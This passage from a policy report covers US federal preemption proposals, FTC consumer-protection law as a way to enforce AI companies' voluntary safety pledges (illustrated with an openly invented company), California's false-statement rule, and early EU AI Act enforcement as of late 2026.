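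Congress has come closest to a replacement with a June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. In return, large frontier developers would have needed an audit by licensed auditors every six months and faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A breach that lasted 90 days could have cost $90 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

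The safety part became a separate bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish plans, report incidents and submit to independent review, and would place the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties in these areas.

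In November Trahan proposed to change that, so that the federal law would override only weaker state laws. If the final text required independent reviews less often than Illinois does, the Illinois audit would presumably survive. The full text isn't available yet, and Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. But the Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan may go ahead without him. A federal law that overrides all the state rules looks less likely than it did in the summer, though Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.

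### When breaking a pledge breaks the law

A voluntary promise can have legal force even without an AI law. American consumer law bans "deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC can act against a company whose actions contradict its public statements. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it would probably affect their choices. Most states have similar laws, which their attorneys general can enforce.

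Larkmoor, the invented company from earlier, promised at a summit to test its models for help with biological weapons and then released one without doing so. Suppose its sales page also told hospitals, "We test every model for severe risks before release", and some of them chose Larkmoor partly for that reason. The FTC would have a fairly strong case, because the claim is specific and false, and customers relied on it.

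The FTC's case would be weaker if Larkmoor had only signed the summit pledge. Its lawyers could argue that no customer had read the pledge and that the company intended to keep the promise when it made it. Loose wording would weaken the case further, because the FTC would first have to show what the company had promised.

Treating broken promises as deception has worked for privacy. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 the company accepted an order requiring it to change its practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. But the first case brought no fine, and the penalty came seven years after the order, which is a very long time in AI. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away one of its main ways of getting money back for consumers.

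Consumer law also has little effect on a company that changes its promise openly. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so it would be hard to argue that the new policy deceived anyone who bought Claude afterwards. The law can't hold companies to pledges they never made. DeepSeek signed none of the American pledges, so it faces less legal risk from them than Microsoft does. If the FTC enforced pledges strictly while signing remained optional, some companies would probably promise less.

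California's law avoids some of these problems for the largest developers. It bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and the state doesn't have to show that a customer relied on the statement. A large developer that falsely claimed to be keeping its Seoul commitments on severe risks could therefore face a fine. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect a company that made an honest mistake about its tests.

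### Enforcement so far

The EU has done the most, although it is still at the stage of requesting information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers in the EU, so he may have seen the letters. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. If the answers aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, according to Mondaq. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

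On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

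The Commission does not appear to have imposed any fine, restriction or recall under the rules for general-purpose models by early December. Four months is a short time to build a case, so this doesn't show that the Commission is unwilling to act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

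In January 2026, the EU opened a formal investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images. It acted under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, months before it could enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. None of the safety pledges xAI had signed dealt with those images, so in this case an existing law covered more than the company's promises.

There seems to be no public record of a penalty under California's law in its first year. This is weak evidence of how well companies have complied, because incident reports are confidential and the state's first summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois can't have penalised anyone yet. The FTC also doesn't seem to have penalised any company for breaking a frontier AI safety pledge, so the argument that it could do so remains untested.
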